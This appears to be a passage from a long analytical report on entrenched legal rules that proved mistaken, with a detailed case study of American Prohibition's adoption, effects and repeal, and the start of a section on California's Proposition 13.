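# Entrenched rules that proved mistaken, and the cost of undoing them

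## What it means to entrench a rule, and how to tell that one was a mistake

Entrenching a legal rule means making it harder to change or repeal than an ordinary law. Written constitutions are the familiar example. A parliament can usually pass a statute with a bare majority, but changing the constitution may take two thirds of its members, a referendum, the consent of regional governments, or some mix of these. Legislators and voters have also entrenched narrower rules, such as bans on alcohol, ceilings on property tax, and limits on government borrowing, because they wanted those rules to outlast the majorities that passed them.

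Sometimes an entrenched rule turns out to be wrong, and its protection makes it harder to correct. The United States ratified a constitutional amendment against the alcohol trade in 1919 and needed another, in 1933, to repeal it. Other cases are disputed. California's Proposition 13 has capped property taxes since 1978, and Germany adopted its debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, in 2009. Critics call both rules mistakes, while defenders want to keep them. Drafters must decide how firmly to entrench a rule before they can know how it will turn out. Legislators now face that decision over artificial intelligence, where some people argue for entrenching safeguards early.

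### How an entrenching statute works

Two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2002), explain the mechanism in *Legislative Entrenchment* with the example of a park. An ordinary statute has some content, P, such as "no bicycles in the park." An entrenching statute has P plus a further provision, R, which governs how a later legislature may repeal or amend it, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority in both the House and the Senate.

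As it stands this has a hole in it. R protects P, but nothing protects R, so a later Congress could repeal R by simple majority and then do the same to P. A further clause protecting R only moves the problem back a step. Posner and Vermeule close the hole with self-reference: their provision R* requires a two-thirds majority to change either P or R* itself. The US Senate does something close to this in its own rules. Under Rule XXII it takes sixty votes to end debate, and under Rule V the rules carry over from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them in the way the rules provide. A motion to lower the bar therefore has to get over a bar of the same kind. (Senate majorities have since found a way past this for nominations, in 2013 and 2017, by voting to reinterpret the rule and leaving its text alone.)

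A bypass reaches a forbidden result by a route the rule does not cover. In the park example, a later majority could define bicycles as two-wheeled vehicles made before 1900 and let everything newer through, fine police officers who ticket cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Posner and Vermeule are not much troubled by this, since courts have to spot evasion under every kind of law. But it matters more than they allow to someone choosing how firmly to entrench a rule, because the harder a rule is to change, the more effort a determined majority will put into getting around it.

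American courts would not respect the bicycle statute. The Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that one legislature may not bind its successors, and in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) it refused to hold Ohio to a law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. Posner and Vermeule argue that the Court should drop this doctrine. Sterk (2003), a law professor, replied that their argument fails because they never settle whether judges should enforce an entrenched statute. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because the people behind Prohibition, Proposition 13 and the debt brake all wrote their rules into constitutions, where courts accept that entrenchment is binding.

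### Formal and practical barriers

A formal barrier is a legal requirement that makes a rule harder to change, such as a two-thirds vote or a compulsory referendum. A practical barrier is resistance from people who gain from a rule or have planned their lives around it, and it appears in no legal text. Posner and Vermeule give a similar example with a second park statute, which replaces the smooth concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles is free to allow them but unwilling to pay for new concrete, so the gravel keeps bicycles out as effectively as the two-thirds clause does.

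Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment. Their leading example is Social Security, the US public pension. Congress could repeal it by the ordinary procedure. The usual explanation for why it doesn't is that the programme created a large, well-organised group of pensioners who defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended.

A rule's long life does not by itself show that it is entrenched. Laws against murder have lasted because people still want them, and Levinson and Sachs would not call those laws entrenched. They keep the word for cases where a present majority wants something else and cannot get it. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on guessing the result of a vote that never takes place. It also leaves out people who came to prefer a programme because they had relied on it, for instance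 by not saving for retirement in other ways. A reformer still has to take them into account, because they will resist change or need compensation whether or not their preference counts as entrenchment.

Formal barriers are easier to compare. California voters can change the state constitution without the legislature by adopting an initiative, a proposed law or constitutional amendment that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* gives the number of signatures required for the 2026 election cycle, and the office's *Initiative and Referendum Qualification Requirements* gives the formula, which is based on turnout at elections for governor. The German row follows Article 79 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and the European row follows the EU's ordinary legislative procedure.

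| Rule | What a change takes | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US statute | A majority in the House and in the Senate, and the president's signature | Two thirds of both houses to override a veto; sixty senators to end debate, under the Senate's rules as of 2002 |
| US Constitution (Article V) | A proposal by two thirds of both houses, then ratification by three quarters of the states (38 of 50) | Two thirds of the states can instead call for a convention to propose amendments; no state loses its equal vote in the Senate without its consent |
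| California constitutional initiative | 874,641 signatures (8% of the last vote for governor), then a simple majority of votes cast | If the legislature proposes the change: two thirds of each house, then a majority of voters |
| German Basic Law | A two-thirds majority in both chambers: the Bundestag, counting all its members, and the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote | No majority can remove the guarantee of human dignity |
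| EU regulation | A proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and a qualified majority in the Council (55% of member states with 65% of the population) | Parliament and Council cannot normally start the process themselves |

The US statute and the EU regulation have no formal protection in the strict sense, since repealing them takes the same steps as enacting them. They can still be hard to repeal because those steps are hard. Levinson and Sachs distinguish two measures of entrenchment. One compares a rule with what a bare majority could do, and by that measure the US Constitution is deeply entrenched. The other compares the difficulty of changing a rule with the difficulty of adopting it, and by that measure the Constitution hardly counts as entrenched, because its founders also needed a supermajority. The cases to watch are those that both measures count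 as entrenched, where a simple majority adopts a rule and later majorities need two thirds to act against it, as happened with Proposition 13 and state taxes.

On paper, California's constitution is the easiest of the three to change. The restrictions fall mainly on the legislature, which can't amend the constitution alone. According to the California Secretary of State, it also has to put changes to ordinary laws that voters passed back to the voters, unless the initiative says otherwise. For everyone else, the obstacle is largely money. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) reported more than $837 million in donations to campaigns over the fourteen measures on the November ballot, plus nearly $179 million for proposals that their sponsors withdrew beforehand. More than half of the total went to the fight over a single tax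 on billionaires, and Rick Hasen, a campaign-finance scholar, warned in the same article against drawing general conclusions from it. A campaign against a rule with less wealthy defenders would cost far less.

The US row is misleading in a different way. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay in the California Law Review, counts 27 successes in roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the US Constitution, or about one in 440. But during the Progressive Era the country adopted four amendments in under a decade, including Prohibition, and some members of Congress wanted to make the procedure stricter because it looked too easy. That procedure, set out in Article V, has not changed since. The essay attributes the added difficulty mostly to changes in politics: sharper division between the parties, more states to persuade, and a habit of seeking constitutional change through courts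 and presidents. It calls the result constructive unamendability, meaning that a text can be amended in law but not in practice. Anyone who entrenches a rule by requiring a certain majority to change it is therefore also guessing how hard that majority will be to assemble decades later.

### Whether to bind successors at all

The classic objection to entrenchment is that one generation has no right to bind another. Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, made this argument in September 1789 in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), when Madison was a member of the first Congress. Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so an act of the people is valid only as long as most of the adults who made it are alive. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that half of all people aged 21 and over would be dead in 18 years and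 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that to enforce it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

He denied that letting the next generation repeal the laws it dislikes would be just as good. Repeal would be equivalent only if majorities could always get their way. He argued that factions take over assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal, and that these obstacles keep laws that need repealing in force. This argument has held up better than his arithmetic, and the amendment record above is decent evidence for it.

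Madison's reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, contains the best statement of the argument from planning. He argued that if all laws lapsed on a set date, most property rights would lapse with them unless the legislature renewed them in time, and the obstacles that make repeal difficult would also make renewal difficult. Property would lose value as the date approached, steady work would lose its reward, and the shrewd would profit at everybody else's expense. He added that some debts are fair to pass on, since a war fought to repel a conquest also benefits the unborn. He also thought people could consent to a law tacitly, by not opposing it. Still, he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens and doubted only that it could serve as a general rule.

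Another defence of entrenchment is that legislators may know in advance that they will be tempted to do something they'd rather not do. Posner and Vermeule describe the closing of US military bases. Members of Congress could agree that some bases had to go, but each expected to give in to local pressure when the list reached their own district, so they handed the choice to a body outside Congress. This bound Congress only weakly, because a simple majority could have taken the power back, though doing so would have had drawbacks. Government borrowing is a clearer example. If a future government needs a supermajority to repudiate its debts, lenders may charge less interest today, so the government gains from the restriction. The argument is strongest when the people who make the rule are the ones it restrains, and when they can name the temptation beforehand. It weakens as the rule ages and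 restrains people who never felt that temptation, or who have a good reason to do what the rule prevents.

Entrenchment can also protect against later office-holders. Whittington (2015), in *Against Very Entrenched Constitutions*, sees a constitution as a tool living citizens use to control their officials, rather than a way for ancestors to govern their descendants. On that view much of Jefferson's objection goes away, because the people who want the limit are alive and the officials it restrains work for them. But the view justifies only as much entrenchment as controlling officials requires. Citizens must still be able to alter the text, and a procedure just hard enough to filter out momentary passions and narrow factions is enough. Whittington argues that if amendment is harder than that, reformers will turn to other means, such as packing the courts.

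The remaining risk is locking in an error, which matters most to someone drafting a rule. The next majority can repeal a bad ordinary law but may be unable to repeal a bad entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule answer that legislatures can already do enormous harm by simple majority. They could sell federal land for next to nothing or abolish the military, and nobody proposes to take those powers away. This is a fair reply to people who want to ban entrenchment, but it helps much less with a particular rule, where the drafter has to ask how likely the rule is to be wrong and how long everyone would be stuck with it. Posner and Vermeule accept that the loss from ignoring later information has to be weighed case by case against the gain from commitment.

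They disagree with Sterk about lobbying. He expects interest groups to abuse entrenchment to make their gains permanent. They reply that a group with a permanent gain no longer has to pay every year to defend it, so total lobbying might not rise. Neither argument settles much without data. Voters seem divided over stricter requirements. Edwards, in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, reports 39 American ballot measures between 2000 and August 2026 that would have added requirements or restrictions to the initiative and referendum process. Voters approved 17 and defeated 22. In November 2026, North Dakota and South Dakota each rejected a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments.

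### When a rule counts as a mistake

People call a rule a mistake when they dislike it, and Whittington warns that any attempt to say which amendments a country "should" have made is likely to become a partisan verdict on the proposals. A usable test needs a basis other than the judge's own politics. In the cases that follow, a rule counts as a mistake if it meets three criteria: it failed its authors' own aims or did harm they had not accepted, evidence that both sides can accept shows this, and the rule stayed in force after people knew about the failure or harm. A rule that meets only some of these criteria is classed as disputed.

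Judging a rule by its makers' aims keeps critics from condemning it for missing a goal nobody set. But this test identifies only rules that disappointed their makers. Article V barred any amendment before 1808 that would have affected the slave trade. That provision did what its drafters wanted, and they had accepted the harm, so by this test it was not a mistake. It was a grave wrong, but showing that requires a moral argument.

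The requirement for shared evidence is the hardest to meet. Official statistics can meet it, as can former supporters who publicly change their minds or a target that the rule's drafters published in advance. A think tank's estimate of what would have happened without the rule usually can't, if the other side has its own estimate. Entrenchment matters for the requirement that the rule stayed in force. Legislatures often pass bad laws and drop many of them. The fault in an entrenched rule is the delay between when its failure was plain and when anyone could act on it. If the rule survived because most voters still liked it, entrenchment did not keep it in force.

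Prohibition comes closest to passing. The amendment that ended it needed the same two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states, which it could not have won if opinion had been evenly divided. That vote shows that people had changed their minds, but showing that the ban failed on its authors' own terms takes separate evidence. Proposition 13 and the debt brake are contested. Proposition 13 promised homeowners lower and more predictable property taxes and delivered them, so its critics have to rely on its side effects, and on whether its authors had accepted those. Californians are still arguing about the two-thirds votes that go with it. Proposition 43, on the November 2026 ballot, would have required two thirds for certain local taxes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026) reported that it was leaning toward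 rejection the day after the election. With the debt brake, the two sides disagree over whether low borrowing was a success or the cause of neglected roads and railways.

Whatever the verdict, each case has three burdens to track. The first is the harm the rule does while it stands, which falls on people who may have had no part in choosing it. The second is the effort of undoing it, which includes the votes, the campaign money, the years, and whatever reformers have to concede to those who would lose. The third is what remains afterwards, as the gravel paths would if a later majority lifted the ban on bicycles. Reducing one burden can add to another. A carve-out, which exempts something from a rule that otherwise stays in force, can be easy to pass and can quickly stop the worst of the harm, but it leaves a more complicated rule, with new beneficiaries who will defend the exemption.

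## Checking that a policy is settled before entrenching it: American Prohibition

Winning two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states shows that a rule has plenty of support at the time, but not that the support will last. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the American alcohol trade, passed both thresholds with votes to spare and was in force for less than fourteen years.

### How the amendment passed

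Campaigners had been trying to ban alcohol in the United States since the mid-nineteenth century. The "drys" worked through bodies such as the Anti-Saloon League, while their opponents, the "wets", drew much of their money from the brewers. Congress proposed the amendment in December 1917, and on 16 January 1919 the thirty-sixth state ratified it, making up the three quarters required. All 48 states except Connecticut and Rhode Island eventually ratified it (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*). In *Are underground markets really more violent?*, a draft study of homicide, Owens (2009) gives the votes in the state legislatures. The opponents were 237 of the 1,547 senators and 1,035 of the 4,817 representatives, so about four legislators in five were in favour.

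The First World War, which the United States joined in April 1917, helped the campaign for Prohibition. Turning grain into whisky looked unpatriotic when the country wanted bread, and many of the big brewers had German names. But the armistice came in November 1918, before ratification was complete and fourteen months before the ban took effect in January 1920.

Money mattered too, although less visibly. In *The Price of Prohibition*, Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the federal income tax, which dates in its modern form from 1913, explains why Congress proposed the amendment only in December 1917, after decades of dry campaigning. For several decades before the war, liquor taxes had brought in about a third of federal revenue, which Congress could not easily give up. Income tax receipts then rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917. In October 1917, Congress passed a tax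 act that it expected to raise $2.5 billion a year, and receipts in 1918 came to $2.3 billion. Next to sums that large, the liquor revenue looked expendable. The timing fits their argument well, but the war produced both the 1917 tax act and the patriotic case against distilling, and a single episode can't separate their effects.

The drys had good reason to want an amendment rather than ordinary laws, because an amendment would be harder for later majorities to undo. The cities, where opposition to Prohibition was strongest, were growing quickly, and the next census was due to shift seats in the House of Representatives towards them. *Rewriting the Constitution* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1993) treats durability as something an interest group must work to obtain. An amendment takes more effort to win than a statute, and whether it is worth that effort depends partly on how well the group's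 opponents can organise.

In 1917, the states' own record gave reason to doubt that the policy was settled. Owens describes three waves of state laws. Thirteen states restricted alcohol in the 1850s, and all but Maine later dropped the restrictions, partly because the Civil War increased governments' need for liquor taxes. Five states banned sales in the 1880s, and two of them had lifted the ban by 1905. The third wave began in Georgia in 1907, only ten years before Congress voted.

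The state laws were also a poor guide to how a national ban would work. Thirty-two states had some legal restriction before 1920, but only thirteen were "bone dry", meaning that they banned imports as well as manufacture and sale. In the others, a drinker could often order liquor from out of state. Most big cities had not chosen to go dry. A conference draft of Livingston's *Murder and the Black Market* covers 64 of the 68 largest cities. Only two of them, Cambridge and Fall River in Massachusetts, went dry by their own vote in the decade before national Prohibition, and Fall River reversed its decision after a year. State or national law forced the other 62 to go dry.

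The clearest sign that Prohibition was not settled came after ratification, when only six states set aside any money to enforce the amendment. A legislature can ratify an amendment without spending anything, but enforcing it takes money from other uses, so budgets are better evidence than votes of how settled a policy is.

### What the amendment fixed and what it left to Congress

The amendment banned the "manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" as drinks, along with their import and export. It left drinking and possession legal, and it took effect a year after ratification to give the authorities time to prepare. It did not define "intoxicating". Congress did that in October 1919 with the Volstead Act, an ordinary statute passed over President Wilson's veto. The act set the limit at 0.5% alcohol and allowed exceptions for medical, religious, scientific and industrial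 use.

The ban was therefore in the Constitution, but the alcohol limit was in an ordinary law. Congress first set the limit at 0.5%, which was strict enough to ban weak beer along with whisky. In the *National Prohibition Cases* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld that limit and held that the amendment by its own force cancelled any law authorising what it banned. Congress could therefore loosen the limit later, but only for drinks it could plausibly call non-intoxicating, which might include weak beer but would never include gin.

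### What happened to drinking

Estimates of how much people drank during Prohibition don't fit very well with the popular picture of a law that everybody ignored. *From Prohibition to Regulation* does, however, describe open violation on a huge scale, with alcohol easy to buy in most of the country.

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists estimate drinking from its consequences. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, rose to 60 or 70% over the next several years, and was virtually unchanged just after repeal. By these estimates, drinking was still about a third lower than before Prohibition once the black market was established. But if legal sales made no immediate difference in 1934, something other than the law,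 perhaps habit or the poverty of the Depression, may have been keeping consumption down by then.

Jacks and colleagues start from recorded consumption per person after repeal, which was 37% of its 1910 peak in 1934 and 58% in 1939, and did not pass the peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably misses a good deal of bootleg liquor. The choice of baseline also matters, because drinking had already dropped sharply by 1916, according to The Conversation's *How Prohibition changed the way Americans drink, 100 years ago*. Critics of Prohibition report a smaller effect. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites the economist Clark Warburton's estimate that purchases may have fallen by only 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

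Deaths from cirrhosis, the scarring of the liver that heavy drinking can cause, give a rough check. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across the states and found that constitutional Prohibition lowered them by about 10 to 20%, while the earlier state bans had hardly any effect. Yet Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, had concluded that the effect on drinking was modest and "possibly even" positive. He suggested that the ban might have made alcohol more attractive or failed to raise prices much. Jacks and colleagues, however, cite estimates that prices rose at least fivefold. Miron is an author of three of these estimates, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the method. Most of the evidence points to a large fall at first and a smaller one later.

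### Health, and the poisoned supply

Several studies find that restricting alcohol saved lives. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, studied the laws that states passed between 1900 and 1920. They dated each law from when enforcement began, allowed for counties that were already dry, and found significantly lower death rates from alcohol-related disease and bad decisions. However, Jacks and colleagues report serious errors in the dataset Law and Marks used for dry counties, with about 75% of entries wrong in the handful of states they checked closely. They don't say how much the errors affect Law and Marks's result.

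Repeal makes a better experiment because it happened at different times in different places. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, followed American counties from 1933 to 1939. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that went wet and by 4.7% in dry counties next to wet ones, where people could drive across the county line to buy alcohol. They estimated that 26,960 infant deaths might be attributable to repeal. Their 2017 version gave about half as many, 13,665, as a minimum. In that version they also acknowledged the main weakness of the argument, that no data exist on how much mothers drank. Heavier drinking by fathers could have caused some of the deaths, through violence or by leaving less money for the household.

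The effects may have lasted a lifetime. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found death rates 3.3% higher between 1990 and 2004 among people born in wet states in the 1930s than among those born in dry ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) describes a study of the opposite change, in which children born under new dry laws lived an average of 0.17 years (about two months) longer. If only the children of women who drank benefited, they could have gained as much as 1.7 years each.

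Deaths from bad liquor have to be weighed against this. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to distil out. Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol ranged from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. Jacks and colleagues got a firmer figure by comparing cities before and after they went wet. Deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes accidental poisoning, fell by 11.6%, or 3,277 urban deaths a year.

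They conclude that repeal probably harmed public health on balance, because the infant deaths outnumbered the accidental deaths avoided. That depends on which estimate of infant deaths one uses. Averaged over the six years from 1934 to 1939, the later estimate is roughly 4,500 deaths a year and the earlier one is about 2,300, which is less than the 3,277 accidental deaths avoided. The two counts also cover different places, since the accident figure is for cities only. The totals are too close for anyone to be confident whether repeal did more harm than good. Officials could at least have stopped the poisoning without a constitutional amendment, since they had chosen to require methanol.

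### Homicide

In economic theory, Prohibition could have either raised or lowered the murder rate. Less drunkenness should mean fewer drunken killings, but smugglers can't sue each other, so they may settle disputes with guns. The usual chart of the national murder rate climbs steeply until 1933 and then drops, and many writers have taken it as proof that Prohibition caused a crime wave.

The chart is misleading because, as Owens explains, the Census Bureau's death statistics covered only ten states in 1900 and did not cover all states until 1933. States with high murder rates joined late, some just before national Prohibition, which raised the recorded national rate even without any increase in murders. When the sociologist Douglas Eckberg estimated figures for the missing states in 1995, the dramatic rise disappeared.

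Owens compared states between 1900 and 1936, using differences in when they adopted and dropped dry laws. Owens (2011) reports that murder rates did not rise on average when alcohol became illegal, and that demographic changes explain most of the trend. In dry states, murders did increase with support for legal alcohol, as one would expect if demand for illegal liquor caused violence. She explained in LSE's *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014) that any extra violence in the black market was roughly offset by fewer drunken homicides. Owens (2014) adds that dry laws concentrated killings among people in their twenties, mainly in northern, urban states with many immigrants, so an average of zero can hide an increase for some groups.

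Livingston studied cities because they rarely chose to go dry themselves, so their bans were not a response to their own crime. In the published version of his paper (Livingston 2016), which covers 1911 to 1929, he finds that state bans reduced homicides as soon as enforcement began but had no measurable effect after three years. A possible reason, given in his conference draft, is that murders were more common under a ban for the same amount of drinking, measured by arrests for drunkenness. A ban therefore reduced a city's murders only if those arrests fell by a third or more.

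Other work finds that bans increased violence. Miron, in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, links stricter enforcement to more homicides in national data, though Owens points out that he used the unadjusted figures. Bodenhorn (2016), in *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*, found that homicide rose by about 30 to 60% in the most affected South Carolina counties after the state took over the liquor trade in 1893. But that result comes from one state, a generation before the 1920s, under a state monopoly that ran its own shops. The state and city studies are a more reliable guide to the 1920s, and they suggest a net effect near zero.

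### How far this makes it a mistake

Prohibition's record is more mixed than people tend to remember. It reduced drinking, as its supporters wanted, and probably liver disease too. But it also caused harm they had not expected, above all the poisonings, and the public did not obey it as a constitutional command is supposed to be obeyed. The case against entrenching Prohibition is stronger than the case against the policy itself. A legislature looking at the same evidence in the late 1920s might well have kept some restrictions, allowed beer, dropped the methanol rule and taxed the rest, but that middle course was mostly out of reach because the ban was in the Constitution.

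### Why it was hard to correct

In March 1929 Congress responded to widespread violations by raising the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling alcohol from six months in prison and a $1,000 fine to five years and $10,000. Congress had a dry majority at the time, and it could change the penalties more easily than the ban itself.

That majority was partly due to an outdated division of House seats. The Constitution requires the seats to be redivided among the states after every census, and the 1920 census was the first to find most Americans living in towns and cities. Congress did not pass a reapportionment law until 1929, and the new division first applied in the election of November 1932. For ten years, the growing urban states had fewer votes than they were due. Prohibition was not the only reason for the delay, but the delay suited the drys.

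Thirteen of the 48 states could block repeal. In the 1930 census, the thirteen smallest, from Nevada with 91,000 people to South Dakota with 693,000, held 5.8 million of the country's 122.8 million people, or 4.7%. In theory, those states could have kept the ban, but the smallest states were not the driest. Rhode Island, one of the thirteen, had never ratified Prohibition. A different group of states withheld support in 1933. According to Jacks and colleagues, South Carolina rejected repeal, North Carolina refused to hold a convention, and eight other states never arranged one. Those ten states had about 15% of the population, and three more would have been enough to keep the ban.

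Arithmetic like this also discourages people from seeking repeal. Boudreaux and Pritchard quote a historian's judgement that few people called for outright repeal before 1930, partly because no amendment had ever been repealed. It is hard to say how much of this was resignation and how much was real support for the ban. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, won by a wide margin over the Democrat Al Smith, who opposed it, although prosperity and Smith's Catholicism also affected the vote. If most voters still accepted Prohibition in 1928, entrenchment was not yet what kept it in force. The delay that the formal barrier clearly caused may be only a year or two.

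States had an easier way to resist, which was to refuse to enforce the ban. The amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it but did not require the states to use that power. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, Maryland never passed one, and California's voters repealed theirs by initiative in November 1932. In those states, enforcement fell to federal agents, who were too few to do it. Refusing to enforce the ban was legal and took only an ordinary vote, but it left both the ban and the black market in place.

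### The way out in 1933

The worsening economy cut federal revenue. Boudreaux and Pritchard calculate that income tax receipts, in constant dollars, fell 60%, from $2.4 billion in 1930 to under $1 billion in 1933, and that total federal receipts fell by more than a third. The government had lost much of the revenue that had made liquor taxes expendable in 1917. Warburton estimated in 1932 that Prohibition had cost the Treasury between $326 million and $1.7 billion in all, a range too wide to be conclusive. Campaigners made bolder claims. Jouett Shouse, who led the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, promised that repeal would raise at least another billion dollars. Some very rich men backed repeal because they hoped taxes on drinkers would replace taxes on them, and trade unions supported it for a similar reason.

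The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal to provide "a proper and needed revenue", and that November Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency and his party won large majorities in Congress. A repeal resolution fell six votes short in the outgoing House in December, but on 20 February 1933 the same House, still apportioned by the 1910 census, approved the Twenty-First Amendment. Pressure from the election was enough to win the House vote without the new map.

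Congress sent the repeal amendment to special state conventions for ratification. Article V also allows ratification by state legislatures, which Congress had used for every earlier amendment. Livingston explains that state politicians felt threatened by temperance groups, so Congress bypassed them. Voters chose the convention delegates, mostly on the single question of repeal, so in many states the process worked like a referendum. It also avoided legislatures in which rural districts had more seats than their population justified.

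Beer came back months before the repeal amendment was ratified. On 22 March, less than three weeks after taking office, Roosevelt signed a statute that legalised beer and light wine of up to 3.2% alcohol by weight. Sales began on 7 April in the states whose own laws allowed them. Congress had in effect declared that drinks of this strength did not intoxicate. Because the alcohol limit was set by statute and not in the Eighteenth Amendment, Congress could raise it in a few weeks with an ordinary law, although it could not have brought back spirits this way. A later section discusses the benefits of keeping numbers out of entrenched texts on subjects other than alcohol.

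Utah, one of the thirteen smallest states, became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Twenty-First Amendment on 5 December 1933, 288 days after Congress proposed it. Ratifying the Eighteenth Amendment had taken 394 days.

### Flexible enough, or rescued by the Depression?

Law & Liberty's *The Merriest Amendment and Constitutional Theory* argues that critics are wrong to call Article V too strict, because Americans quickly agreed the Eighteenth Amendment was a mistake and removed it. It adds that a damaging failure got into the Constitution even under the present rules, and that an easier procedure would let in more. The second argument is stronger, since the requirement of three quarters of the states did not stop Prohibition and a lower threshold would certainly not have done so.

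Boudreaux and Pritchard argue instead that repeal needed an economic collapse. They quote a House leader of the repeal campaign, who admitted in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years". Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 9% in 1934 and 13% by 1936. Boudreaux and Pritchard's account explains both amendments with one cause: Congress could afford a ban when income tax revenue was high but not when it fell sharply. It also fits what happened to the dry laws of the 1850s. But it rests on two votes and one politician's guess, and they accept that other forces contributed. Jacks and colleagues describe support for Prohibition weakening during the 1920s over crime, doubts about whether the ban worked, and the reach of federal power. The Depression may only have made repeal come sooner.

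The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Once opinion had moved far enough, the repeal procedure took less than ten months. That speed doesn't show how long opinion would have taken to move without a crisis, or what happens when support for repeal stops at 60%. A drafter reassured by the 1933 repeal is counting on a similarly large shift in opinion, which most bad rules never produce.

### What repeal left behind

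The Twenty-First Amendment left the decision on alcohol sales to the states rather than restoring a national market. Many states passed the decision on to counties and towns, which held their own votes. This local option was the main compromise that secured ratification. Jacks and colleagues count 2,120 counties where at least some sales were legal by 1935 and 991 that were still dry. Eight states remained entirely dry, and Mississippi, Oklahoma and Kansas banned commercial sales through the 1940s. Where sales were legal, states set closing hours, age limits and licensing rules, and some ran the trade themselves. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* notes the irony that drinking became more restricted after repeal. Seventeen states still directly control the wholesale or retail sale of some alcohol.

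Repeal also left a drafting error. Section 2 of the Twenty-first Amendment was supposed to let states keep alcohol out, even though states normally may not block trade from other states. In *How to Violate the Constitution Without Really Trying*, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe (1995) points out that the section directly prohibits bringing alcohol into a state in violation of that state's laws, and gives the states no power. Almost everything else in the Constitution restrains governments, so a private citizen can violate it in only two ways. These are enslaving somebody, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids, and bringing alcohol into a state illegally.

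The wording Tribe criticises has caused practical problems. Because Section 2 does not expressly authorise anything, judges have had to work out how far a state may go, such as whether it may use its liquor laws to distort the national market. The section gave Congress no new power either, so the statutes that enforce it rest on Congress's ordinary power over interstate commerce. The courts have mostly read the section as its drafters meant it, so the damage is modest, but the litigation has gone on for decades.

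Tribe was writing because Senator Nancy Kassebaum had just dropped her opposition to a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution. She had compared it to Prohibition and said, "We may just have to get it out of our system." Tribe replied that anyone voting for an amendment on the assumption that the country can always repeal it should first work out how to enforce it and how to get out of it. He cites the repeal of Prohibition as an exit that nobody had planned. An earlier draft of the repeal amendment would have let Congress regulate sales in bars. Congress removed that clause but left Section 2 unchanged.

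## Working out who will defend a rule once it pays them: California's Proposition 13

Proposition 13, the limit on property tax that Californians voted into their constitution in June 1978, saves a very large number of owners money every year, and they would see any change on their next bill. By contrast, hardly anyone in 1933 could say in public that ending Prohibition would cost them money, and the bootleggers, who stood to lose the most, couldn't lobby. Amending California's constitution takes only a simple majority of voters, yet Proposition 13's central rules are still in force after 48 years. Anyone drafting a rule like this has to ask who will be making money from it in twenty or thirty years, and whether the people who pay for it will have a vote.

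### What the measure did

Property tax is a yearly charge on the value of land and buildings, and in the United States it pays for schools, police and other local services. Before 1978, each Californian city, county and school district set its own rate every year. Together the rates averaged 2.67% of a property's value, according to *Common Claims About Proposition 13* (2016) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. House prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s, and tax bills rose with them. Advocates of Proposition 13 argued that rising taxes were forcing elderly and low-income families to sell their homes (Ferreira 2010, *You Can Take It With You*), and 65% of voters supported the measure.

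Four of its rules matter here:

- Local governments together may charge no more than 1% of a property's assessed value, which is its value for tax purposes. They may add extra amounts to repay certain debts.
- The assessed value may rise by 2% a year or by the rate of inflation, whichever is lower.
- When a property changes hands, the county assessor resets its assessed value to the purchase price. People who already owned property in 1978 started from its 1975–76 value.
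- A local government needs the approval of two thirds of voters for a special tax, meaning a tax for a stated purpose such as parks.

The measure also requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature for state tax increases, which the next section takes up.

Property tax payments fell by roughly 60% almost at once. The measure did not say how local governments should divide what was left, so the state gave each one the share it had collected before 1978. As a result, the rates that local officials chose in the 1970s still largely determine who gets the money. Within Los Angeles County, some cities receive less than 10% of the property tax and others more than 30%.

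### Two identical houses

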